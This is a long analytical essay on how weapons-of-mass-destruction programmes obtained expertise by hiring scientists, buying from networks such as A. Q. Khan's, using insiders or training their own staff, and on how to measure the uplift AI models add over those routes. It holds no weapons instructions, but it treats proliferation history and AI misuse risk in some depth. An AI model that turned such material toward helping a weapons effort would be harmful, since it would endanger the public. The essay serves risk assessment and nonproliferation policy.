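# How weapons programmes recruited human experts, and whether AI replaces them

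## What a weapons programme lacks when it lacks experts

Governments usually group nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together as weapons of mass destruction. Nine states have nuclear weapons, more ran chemical or biological programmes in the twentieth century, and a few terrorist groups have tried to make such weapons. Many of these efforts began without the scientists and engineers they needed, so their leaders hired people, bought designs and training from foreign suppliers, or relied on someone who already worked in the right laboratory.

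Large language models (AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer technical questions in conversation) might now stand in for some of those people. In 2023 a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI lowers the barriers to developing such weapons, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Whether AI does lower them, and for whom, depends a good deal on what the missing people would have contributed and who could have hired them anyway.

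### Materials, equipment, money and know-how

Writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, Dennis, in *The Less Apparent Component*, gave an admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon. It runs from enriched uranium or plutonium through processing plants, computing power, money and a test site to physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. Most of this sorts into four heaps: materials, equipment, money, and know-how, meaning the knowledge and skill needed to make something work. A chemical or biological programme needs the same four, with different contents. (The institutions fit none of them, and they matter too: Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that past programmes could gather the right information and expertise and still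 fail through poor organisation and management.)

Dennis observes that most efforts against proliferation have targeted materials and equipment, which inspectors can count and customs officers can seize. Know-how is harder to see and harder to buy. Dennis gives the example of Libya's leader Muammar Gaddafi, who bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate.

Equipment can also replace know-how over time. When the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, and today a user needs little more than training on the machine. So the skills that a programme lacked in 1950 or 1990 are not necessarily the ones it would lack today.

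### Why know-how tends to travel with people

Some know-how can be fully written down. The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher and that written instructions do not fully convey. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that a cyclist knows how to keep her balance, yet may have no idea, or a quite mistaken idea, of how she does it. A teacher can give her instructions, but they leave a gap that she has to close by her own effort. Polanyi thought that much of professional training worked like this. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks, but the reading is useless to them until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

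MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describing tacit knowledge as something held by people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Their best-known case is the first Soviet bomb, which they also covered that summer in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the device that his colleagues tested at the Trinity site the following month. Although the Soviet designers who set out to copy it were among the most sophisticated physicists in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

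The Soviet programme spent part of those four years producing plutonium in a country wrecked by the war, and MacKenzie and Spinardi don't estimate how much each cause added to the delay. The four years are therefore a poor measure of how long the learning took, but they are fair evidence that the Soviet team still had to do that learning even with the documents.

Even a well-placed person has only part of a programme's know-how. After the war, Britain had Fuchs and other scientists who had worked on the Trinity bomb, but its attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme. Los Alamos had eventually needed several thousand staff. The machinists who shaped the metal and the technicians who assembled the weapons had their own tacit knowledge, as Dennis notes, and a physicist who knew the design did not necessarily share it.

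Knowledge can be "tacit" because nobody can put it into words, as with riding a bicycle, or because nobody has bothered to, or nobody outside the original workshop knows that it matters. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes a case of unstated but explainable knowledge from Iran's programme to enrich uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin at very high speed. Iranian engineers had the parts and plenty of information, but a significant number of their centrifuges destroyed themselves, and at first nobody knew why. The cause was a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts during assembly, which an experienced colleague could have corrected in one sentence. The engineers worked it out themselves, but they lost the machines and probably some weeks.

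Such setbacks are roughly typical of a programme that lacks tacit knowledge. Dennis expects such a programme to fail more often in its early stages, spend more and take longer, but he doubts that the lack would stop a determined state. Carrigan adds that experienced people reduce the number of experiments and the amount of material a programme needs, which may help to keep it secret. How much the lack matters also depends on how good the weapon has to be. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasised skill, but did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly.

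### Hiring, buying, and using insiders

A programme with a gap in its know-how has three ways of filling it from outside.

A weapons programme can fill a gap in its expertise by recruiting an expert, a trained person whom it employs, persuades or converts. The expert brings tacit knowledge and stays available to answer questions. Peaceful science also works this way. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, had access to many published papers from the Berkeley group that invented it, but often could not build one without a Berkeley student on the staff. When the physicist Merle Tuve decided to build one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Dennis sees the same logic in Iran's apparent use of Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, as an instructor in one specialised skill.

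A programme that lacks experts can buy from a proliferation network, a group of people and firms that sells weapons-related designs, parts and training across borders. The buyer gets some know-how, but Libya's dealings with the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan suggest that this may not make up for a lack of experts. Khan apparently promised the Libyans a ready-made system for producing nuclear weapons, but Dennis could not see who in Libya would have been able to use it. Even if the whole system had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a weapon.

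A programme can also use an insider, a person with authorised access to a sensitive laboratory, company or weapons programme. Insiders like Fuchs pass on what they can copy or remember, and the recipients must still learn to use it. Other insiders have the skill and access to act alone, without a programme.

These routes overlap. If the press reports that Dennis relies on are right, Khan learned about enrichment while working at the European company URENCO, and a network later sold what he had learned as an insider.

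The alternative to all three is for a programme to train its own people, which states with nuclear ambitions usually seem to have done. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would leave in large numbers for states such as Libya and North Korea. Carrigan points out that this exodus never happened. She finds that states that built nuclear weapons, or made substantial progress towards them, almost always relied on their own scientists and engineers, though many of the first generation had studied abroad. South Africa sent five future laboratory heads to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, mostly to learn peaceful nuclear technology, and at least one of them later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan sees the same pattern in Britain, France, China, Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran.

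Her claim that successful states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work fits the later programmes better than the first. Enrico Fermi, whose group achieved the first chain reaction in 1942, had emigrated from Italy only a few years before. Her cases are also all state nuclear programmes. Those states had universities to draw on and students whom foreign laboratories would accept, and a terrorist cell has neither. Training is slow even for the best equipped. By Dennis's account, the American weapons laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and at the height of the Cold War they had only about fifty people at that level.

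### Measuring what AI adds

If a programme can get expertise by hiring, buying, using insiders or training, an AI model should be judged by how much it improves on those options. This improvement is usually called uplift, but people use the word in several senses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, whereas the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has also used the word for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next.

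Here uplift means the rise in an actor's chance of success that AI brings, compared with the best help the actor could get without it:

*uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success with the best expertise otherwise obtainable*

"With AI" means with AI in addition to whatever else the actor can get, since an actor can use both a chatbot and human experts. The chances with and without AI must cover the same period, say five years. Otherwise, a state that would eventually train its own experts would show no uplift, even if a model halved the time it needed.

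AI developers have mostly compared their models with weaker help than a hired expert. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, collects the biological-risk thresholds of six companies as of May 2025. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with online resources as of 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research or tools. None of the six used a hired expert as the baseline. This makes little difference for a novice (a person without specialist training in the relevant field, though perhaps with a science degree) who has no money or contacts, because public information is the best help they can get. For a state that could hire a specialist, it makes the model look more useful than it is.

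The total effect of AI is then a sum over types of actor:

*total effect = sum of (number of actors × attempts per actor per year × uplift)*

The result is the expected number of extra successes per year. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a similar structure for lone actors, meaning individuals or groups of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He sorts people by training and estimates how many are in each category, what share could do the technical work, and how many would try in a given year. He also assumes that the rate of attempts rises among less trained people once AI can help them. The sum above leaves out this increase. The omission matters because a person who would never have tried without AI adds his whole chance of success, not only the uplift.

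### An invented example

Suppose an actor succeeds only if it gets its materials, equipment and money together and someone solves the technical problems. Its chance of success is the first probability multiplied by the second. Suppose also, using made-up numbers, that an expert solves the problems 80% of the time, a staff without an expert 10%, the same staff with an AI model 40%, and an expert with the model 84%. The model helps the expert only a little because the expert already knows most of what the model could provide.

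| Actor | Chance of having everything else in place | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employs the right expert | 50% | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Employs nobody, cannot hire | 50% | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Employs nobody, cannot hire, has little money | 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points |

The model is the same in every row. An actor with premises and funds but no expert gains the most from it, while an actor with an expert gains little because it already has most of what the model supplies.

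The chance of success quadruples in both the middle and bottom rows, but the gain in the bottom row is a fiftieth of the size because know-how was not the only thing missing. This is why uplift should be defined as a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines it as a ratio, which is a reasonable way to describe how much one attacker improves, but would make the two actors without an expert look alike. Fifty attempts by actors in the bottom row add as many expected successes as one attempt by an actor in the middle row, so the number of actors in each row can matter as much as what the model can do.

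An actor that has no expert but has an even chance of finding one if it looks starts at 22.5%, halfway between 5% and 40%. With the model it reaches 31%, an uplift of 8.5 points. The more often recruitment works, the closer this actor comes to the one that already has an expert, and the less AI adds. Past attempts to hire, buy and use insiders are the main evidence on how often recruitment works.

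The weakest assumption in the example is that the expert gains only four percentage points on the technical problems. An expert may well gain the most from a model. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If the model raised the untrained staff's success rate on these problems only from 10% to 12%, their uplift would fall to one point and the order of the first two rows would reverse. However, an expert who already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points on the technical problems, while a staff that succeeds 10% of the time can gain up to 90.

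The sum also treats every success as equal, although a state's arsenal is not equivalent to a single attack by a lone actor. Chan and colleagues expect states and groups with similar resources to gain less from AI in relative terms, since they start from a high level, but think that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities. Righetti chose to study lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference.

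## States that hired scientists

Governments have hired foreign weapons scientists often enough for historians to compare the results. Many of the best-documented recruits were Germans and Austrians who worked for the United States, the Soviet Union, Argentina, Egypt, Iraq and other countries between 1945 and 1990. Some saved their employers years of work. Others delivered little, often because the employer lacked the industry to use their advice or the knowledge to judge it.

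### Germans and Austrians after 1945

When the Second World War ended, German engineers knew more about long-range rockets than anyone else. The US Army brought Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues to Texas under Operation Paperclip, a programme that eventually moved about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to the United States. Von Braun's team had designed, built and fired the V-2, the missile that Germany used against London, so they had practical experience that American engineers lacked. For several years the Army had them do little more than help launch captured V-2s. Their first big missile for the Army, the nuclear-capable Redstone, flew in 1953, eight years after the first of them arrived. Lack of money was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of know-how, since missile budgets stayed small until the Korean War.

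The Soviet Union also needed foreign expertise for its weapons programmes, but it took specialists by force. In October 1946, Soviet authorities rounded up more than 2,000 German specialists in a single operation and sent them east by train, many with their families. A group of rocket engineers under Helmut Gröttrup helped Soviet colleagues reproduce the V-2, and the copy flew in 1948. Soviet managers kept the Germans away from the newest designs and sent most of them home during the 1950s, by which time Soviet engineers had learned what they needed.

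Other Germans joined the Soviet bomb programme. The chemist Nikolaus Riehl, who had run uranium production at a German company, helped a Soviet factory make pure uranium metal in time for the first Soviet reactor, which started up in December 1946. He could do this quickly because he had done much the same job before and Soviet industry could build what he asked for.

The captives who worked on centrifuges had a harder task, because nobody had yet made such a machine run reliably. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts their work, drawing on research by R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear proliferation. The wartime American programme had given all its centrifuge work to one physicist, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia. In 1941 it gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, a rival method of enriching uranium. But Beams never got his machines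 to work well enough, and the programme dropped them in 1944. In the early 1950s the physicists Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, working with others in Soviet captivity, solved the mechanical problems. They had no secret science or special materials, and most of their engineering ideas dated from around 1900.

After several years, the Soviet Union got from its captives a working centrifuge, which the best-funded weapons programme in the world had failed to develop. Once Zippe knew how to build the machine, he could show others much faster. US intelligence agents intercepted him after the Soviets released him in 1956, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, and he eventually agreed to repeat his work at the University of Virginia, where Beams had failed. He did so in 1958 and 1959. The work seems to have been unclassified. Wellerstein notes that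 when Washington tried to restrict the technology in 1960, it could bind only people in the United States, although foreigners elsewhere had made the key developments. URENCO, Khan's later employer, built on those developments.

### Employers who could not judge their experts

From about 1960, President Gamal Abdel Nasser's government in Egypt hired West German and Austrian engineers on the open market to build jet aircraft and rockets. The rocket group included two experienced specialists, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke. Egypt had almost no rocket engineers of its own, and at first the foreign engineers filled the gap well. In July 1962 Egypt launched several test rockets and then paraded others through Cairo. The Israeli government feared that the rockets would one day carry chemical or radioactive warheads.

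Egypt flew its first test rockets after about two years, but the programme never produced a reliable guidance system. Without one the rockets had little military value, and after five years Egypt still had no dependable weapon. Meanwhile, Israeli agents threatened the foreign engineers and sent letter bombs, and Heinz Krug, who ran a company that supplied the project, disappeared in Munich in September 1962. West Germany offered some of the engineers jobs at home. Most had left by the mid-1960s, and the programme declined. Egypt had trained too few of its own people to continue without them. It is hard to say whether it would have solved the guidance problem if they had stayed.

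Unlike Nasser's engineers, who were competent, the physicist Ronald Richter did not deliver what he promised Argentina's president, Juan Perón. The Austrian-born Richter met Perón in 1948 and said he could produce energy by controlled nuclear fusion, which no one had done. Perón gave him lavish funds and a laboratory on Huemul Island, in a Patagonian lake, for what was a power project rather than a weapons programme. In March 1951 Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled fusion, which foreign physicists doubted at once. In 1952 a commission that included the Argentine physicist José Antonio Balseiro visited the island, examined Richter's demonstrations and found no sign of fusion. The government closed the project later that year.

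Argentina lost about four years to Richter. Perón could not tell whether Richter's claims were sound, and for most of that time he did not let anyone who could tell examine the work. Argentina had qualified people all along, and once physicists were allowed in, they needed only a short visit to settle the question.

The American programme made a milder version of the same mistake with Beams. Wellerstein points out that it usually entrusted each enrichment method to a single eminent scientist, which was risky if that scientist went in the wrong direction. But it paid for several methods at once and had staff who could compare them, so it could continue if one expert disappointed. An employer who depends on one recruit lacks that protection. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001) quotes a 1993 interview in which an Iraqi centrifuge specialist gave much the same view, saying that in dealing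 with foreign helpers, "you must know a lot yourself."

South Africa's apartheid government started Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. He recruited chemists, vets and biologists from South African universities and research institutes. By the time the programme closed in the early 1990s, it had made large quantities of irritants for crowd control and small amounts of poisons for killing opponents. Although it had trained local staff from the start, it is not known to have produced a biological weapon fit for the battlefield.

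That is partly because the government was more interested in riot control and assassination than in mass killing. But Ouagrham-Gormley counts South Africa among the programmes held back by poor organisation and management, and argues that secrecy makes this worse because it stops knowledge from spreading among the staff. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, found in 1998 that the military command had approved large sums for work it did not understand and had relied on Basson to understand the programme as a whole.

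### Iraq's centrifuge advisers

According to Albright, the leaders of Iraq's centrifuge programme realised early that Iraqi industry could not make the parts of a modern Western centrifuge accurately enough. They wanted a small group of machines running fairly soon, so they looked for foreigners who had already built centrifuges.

Iraq found three Germans who had worked for a contractor to URENCO: Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl Heinz Schaab. According to a history of nuclear smuggling on exportcontrols.info, Stemmler and Busse visited a site where Iraq was secretly making centrifuge parts. Foreign experts helped Iraq obtain designs, which let it order parts years before it could have designed its own. In a little over two years, from 1988 to the summer of 1990, Iraq went from an unpromising older type of centrifuge to testing a modern prototype, but it did not have a working enrichment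 plant.

Schaab also agreed to go to Iraq for several weeks to set up a specialised machine for making one of the most difficult parts. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, before the machine could arrive, and the resulting sanctions stopped the delivery. Iraq already had designs from abroad and had sent 22 of its centrifuge staff on a training course at a German company in 1989. That it still wanted Schaab to come in person suggests how valuable the advisers were.

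Iraq took a different path with the weapon itself. When work on it began in 1987, Albright writes, the Iraqis started from declassified information about the Manhattan Project. They could not tell how accurate or complete this was, so they planned to test every major component extensively. An experienced weapons designer might have told them which parts of the documents to trust. Without one, they expected to pay for the answer in experiments and time. (The 1991 Gulf War ended the programme, so nobody knows how long the testing would have taken.)

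### Iran and Vyacheslav Danilenko

Analysts still argue over Vyacheslav Danilenko, Iran's best-known foreign adviser. He spent decades working with explosives at Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two main Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, reported that a foreign expert with this kind of background had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. The agency said it had strong indications that the expert had helped Iran with an explosive system relevant to nuclear weapons. It did not name him, but newspapers identified him as Danilenko within days.

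Nobody seriously disputes that Danilenko was in Iran, but analysts disagree about what he taught there. The IAEA said it had confirmed his stay in three ways, including through Danilenko himself. After his weapons work, he had specialised in making tiny industrial diamonds with explosives, and this was the stated purpose of his work in Iran. He told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that he was not a nuclear physicist and had not founded the Iranian programme. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer and former IAEA inspector, considered the civilian explanation credible and thought the agency had made too much of thin evidence. Other analysts, including Albright, replied that the two kinds of work draw on similar skills, so a genuine diamond contract would not rule out help with a weapon.

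Both sides could be partly right, because a lecture on the physics of explosions may be useful to a listener whose purpose the lecturer does not know or prefers not to ask about.

Even by the IAEA's account, Danilenko filled only one of many gaps in Iran's programme, and a narrow one. In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, but that this effort had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills. This suggests that about six years with a Soviet veteran did not bring Iran close to a finished weapon. It is weak evidence of how well he taught, because Iran's leaders seem to have halted the coordinated work for political reasons.

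### The feared exodus from the former Soviet Union

After 1991 Western governments feared that thousands of Soviet weapons scientists would go to work for other states, as Danilenko did. *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (Shalkovskyi, 2002) cites earlier research that put the Soviet chemical weapons programme at about 30,000 people and the biological programme at about 60,000. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Western governments learned the full size of the biological programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Those governments could therefore hardly have had a complete list of who might leave.

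These scientists had strong reasons to go. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. A mid-level researcher in the mid-1990s earned about $100 a month, according to a common estimate cited in a National Academies Press report. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Danilenko's old laboratory, killed himself. According to a policy memo from the academic network PONARS Eurasia, he could no longer bear that his staff had gone unpaid for more than five months and were "close to starvation."

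*The New York Times* reported in December 1998 that Iranian representatives had approached former Soviet bioweapons scientists and offered as much as $5,000 a month, about fifty times their Russian salaries. Several scientists had reportedly gone to Iran, but most of those the newspaper interviewed said they had refused. Another National Academies Press report suggests that some were deterred because biology in most of the interested countries was fairly unsophisticated, and good scientists did not want to move somewhere with worse laboratories.

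Shalkovskyi concluded that very few chemical and biological specialists left Russia for weapons work in the 1990s, but that Iran and Syria hired some of them. He worked from published literature and press reports, which would miss a well-hidden recruit. Still, his finding fits Carrigan's that the mass exodus never happened. Many institutes did lose about half their scientific staff over ten years, by a common estimate in a later National Academies Press report, but a great many of those who left took other jobs in Russia or emigrated for ordinary reasons.

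Western money may have helped keep the rest at home. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, and a similar centre followed in Ukraine. The centres paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research in their own institutes. In 2005 the ISTC paid $43.9 million to 24,984 scientists and team members, an average of about $1,760 each, which was modest by Western standards but useful on a Russian research salary. After seventeen years the ISTC had spent over $850 million on more than 2,700 projects, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. Russian officials and security agencies had long complained about its privileges, and in 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would withdraw.

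In a report published by National Academies Press, a committee that reviewed the ISTC for the US National Research Council thought that the centre had reduced scientists' incentives to sell their knowledge, but could not by itself stop determined espionage. A grant programme also could not show how many scientists would have left without it.

### How many scientists would have gone

For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), the American researchers Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, which Washington still counted as a "rogue state" at the time.

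Ball gave more detail in a 2004 lecture, which the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises. Among scientists who had received Western grants, 12% would consider such a move, against 25% of those who had not. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Experience of weapons research made no difference in either direction. (The percentages do not quite fit together. Two equal groups at 12% and 25% would average 18.5%, while Ball gave the overall figure as 21%. Missing answers or statistical adjustments may explain the gap.)

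The survey largely missed nuclear weapons scientists because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes. They instead questioned people elsewhere whose work could be relevant to weapons. The question was also milder than the headline suggests, since it covered only whether respondents would consider working in their own field in such a country. That could lead to a weapons project, but a scientist might say yes with a university post in mind. Willingness to consider a move also does not mean a scientist will make one, as the small number of known departures shows.

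Ball and Gerber took the gap between the two groups as evidence that Western grants work. The State Department's programme for the ISTC paid for the study, which is some reason for caution, but the larger problem is that the grants were not awarded at random. The winners were presumably better scientists with better prospects, and might have been less tempted to work for Iran anyway. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, their conference paper on the survey, offers a partial answer. Russian grants also go to successful scientists, yet the paper found that they made no difference to willingness to go. A sceptic could reply that Western grants favour people who already have Western contacts, and therefore better options than North Korea.

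*Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper from the same researchers' survey, reports that most respondents had adapted to the new ways of funding science and that many felt responsible for the uses of their work. Younger scientists were more inclined to put individual interests first, but they also had the least knowledge of Soviet weapons to pass on.

Even a small share of willing scientists might be plenty for a weapons programme. If 20% of a few thousand specialists would consider an offer, several hundred candidates are available, and Iraq's centrifuge effort relied on three main German advisers. Finding a scientist with the missing skill and transferring that skill is harder. Vogel argues in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that researchers still poorly understand how a departing scientist would transfer bioweapons knowledge.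 Soviet bioweapons work involved large teams, and a single member might not be able to reproduce the team's knowledge elsewhere.

### States that managed without foreign experts

The strongest evidence that states can do without such recruits comes from centrifuge programmes. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states can build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign assistance. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he put the number of programmes at 21 and said that his team had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

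Published accounts differ on how many countries succeeded alone. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so alone, and that several others could have. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives fourteen, but counts countries that acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". A country could have used few people and still have had foreign advice, so the two figures need not conflict. Jenkins's figure, just under two-thirds of the total, is the relevant one for whether a state has to look abroad.

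The staff needed to enrich uranium for a weapon can be small. The gaseous-diffusion plant that the Americans built at Oak Ridge during the Second World War employed about 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s, however, "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year, according to a passage by Kemp quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Civilian nuclear programmes also train people who could join such a staff. In *Moving Beyond Pretense*, Sokolski credits the engineer Susan Voss with showing how much relevant know-how comes with a peaceful nuclear power programme.

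By contrast, Albright wrote in 2001 that few states seeking nuclear weapons had been able to manage without outside help. The two disagree partly because they looked at different cases. Albright studied states that tried to buy what they needed, above all Iraq, which wanted a modern centrifuge quickly. Kemp asked what a country needs to build a simple one, and he accepts that export controls still make advanced centrifuges harder to get. A state that can wait and will settle for an older design has much less need of experts like Stemmler or Schaab.

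The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an American study from the early years of the centrifuge. In it, Union Carbide, a government contractor, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could develop a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. If that is right, a foreign adviser mostly saves a state time. He may decide whether it succeeds within three years, but may hardly change its chance of success over twenty.

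Kemp's evidence is limited because enriching uranium is only one part of making a bomb, and several of his countries, such as Italy and Sweden, never built one. "Without foreign assistance" also does not mean without foreign knowledge. Zippe's work in Virginia had been open for anyone to read, and many later programmes drew on it without having to hire him.

Kemp sees one barrier that technology has not removed, the need to know how to run a research and development programme. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly because their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions kept them from running one well. A foreign centrifuge expert could do little to change those institutions.

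### Iran since 2024

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed at least 14 of its nuclear scientists, raising the question of how easily a state can replace its own experts. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press (AP) that losing the whole group had set the programme back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, told the AP that the blueprints would survive and that the next generation of PhD students would be able to work things out. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that strikes could not destroy knowledge built up over decades.

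Zarka had an interest in claiming success, but his point about the whole group deserves some weight. If one member of a team dies, the others can train a successor. If most of the team dies at once, a successor may have only the documents, and MacKenzie and Spinardi expected know-how to be lost in roughly that situation. Earlier killings had removed scientists one or a few at a time. Assassins killed four between 2010 and 2012, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the reputed head of Iran's past weapons work, in November 2020. Five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level up to that point. But enrichment employed a large and experienced workforce by then, so its progress is weak evidence of how well a small group of weapons specialists could recover.

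Iran also seems to have kept looking abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that a small group of Iranians, including a nuclear scientist, had visited Russian research institutes a year earlier. The newspaper did not establish that the Russians had passed on any weapons know-how. The visit took place ten months before the Israeli attack that killed senior Iranian scientists, so if the Iranians were seeking expertise, they wanted it while those scientists were still alive.

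## Networks that sold designs, parts and training: the A. Q. Khan case

Libya, Iran and North Korea bought centrifuge technology from one proliferation network led by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Libya never finished an enrichment plant. Iran got its first complete group of centrifuges working about nineteen years after its first purchase, and North Korea, which started later, probably took little more than a decade. Pakistan, where the network began, employed Khan himself. Because the sellers and many of the goods were the same, comparing these four programmes gives some idea of how far a buyer can get with shipped goods and short training courses.

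### From a Dutch contractor to Pakistan

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for FDO, an engineering laboratory that did contract work for URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1974 he got access to classified centrifuge designs. According to a veteran of the programme cited by the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the Dutch partner was in a hurry to set up a German machine and so gave Khan a large amount of design data. India's first nuclear explosion, also in 1974, apparently prompted Khan to copy blueprints for Pakistan. He left Europe in 1975.

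Khan was therefore an insider before his own country recruited him as an expert. He took home designs for several centrifuges, contacts in European industry and whatever he had learned from the experienced centrifuge engineers around him. The Dutch government investigated the affair from 1975 to 1980 and concluded that Pakistan had obtained a Dutch design and reproduced it. The Dutch tightened their security, but Germany did not learn from their experience, and Iraq later found its German advisers at another URENCO contractor.

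In his 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Alexander Montgomery points out that URENCO had already abandoned the main design when Khan stole it, and that Khan's plans were incomplete and partly inaccurate. The plans also did not explain why the designers had chosen one material or dimension over another. Without those reasons, an engineer cannot easily tell which features he may change.

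Pakistani engineers had been planning a simpler centrifuge but gave it up for Khan's design. Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that Pakistan needed six years to complete its eventual design, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own. The comparison is not quite fair, because Pakistan's machine was more complicated. Still, Pakistan seems to have taken on a harder project because it had the stolen drawings.

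Pakistan completed that project. Khan stayed for decades and ran a laboratory with a large staff, who could keep working on the faults for as long as the government funded them. By Montgomery's account, though, hardly anyone supervised Khan, and the enrichment programme competed harmfully with a plutonium programme.

According to press reports that Dennis cites, China also gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's work, because its staff still had to learn for themselves how to build one. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

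### A purchasing network begins to sell

Pakistani industry could not make everything the enrichment programme needed, so agents at Pakistan's embassies bought parts and machinery abroad, often through engineers and traders whom Khan knew. The same people could serve other customers with little change, because the suppliers already knew how to make the parts and wanted more orders, and Khan had old Pakistani parts and blueprints to dispose of.

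Khan started looking for buyers earlier than investigators first thought. Christopher Clary's 2004 essay *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, published by the Acronym Institute, estimated that Pakistani technology had been on offer for up to fifteen years before the first reports of it in 2002. That would date the sales to about 1987, when Iran received its first blueprints. Libya first told inspectors that it had turned to Khan in 1995. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, members of the network then gave the IAEA information that conflicted with this account, and Libya changed the date of first contact to about a decade earlier.

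Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell him centrifuge technology, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency's closing report on Libya. The official turned him down because Libya did not have the people to run such a programme. His successors later bought the technology, but he seems to have judged the country's position better than they did.

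Iraq also declined. Khan reportedly approached it in autumn 1990, just after the invasion of Kuwait, and the Iraqis feared a sting. David Albright and Michael Rietz, who attended the Swiss trial of three members of the network, say in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the network also tried to supply South Africa, and that some of its members supplied India's centrifuge programme. If they are right about India, Pakistan's main enemy, at least part of the network was motivated by money.

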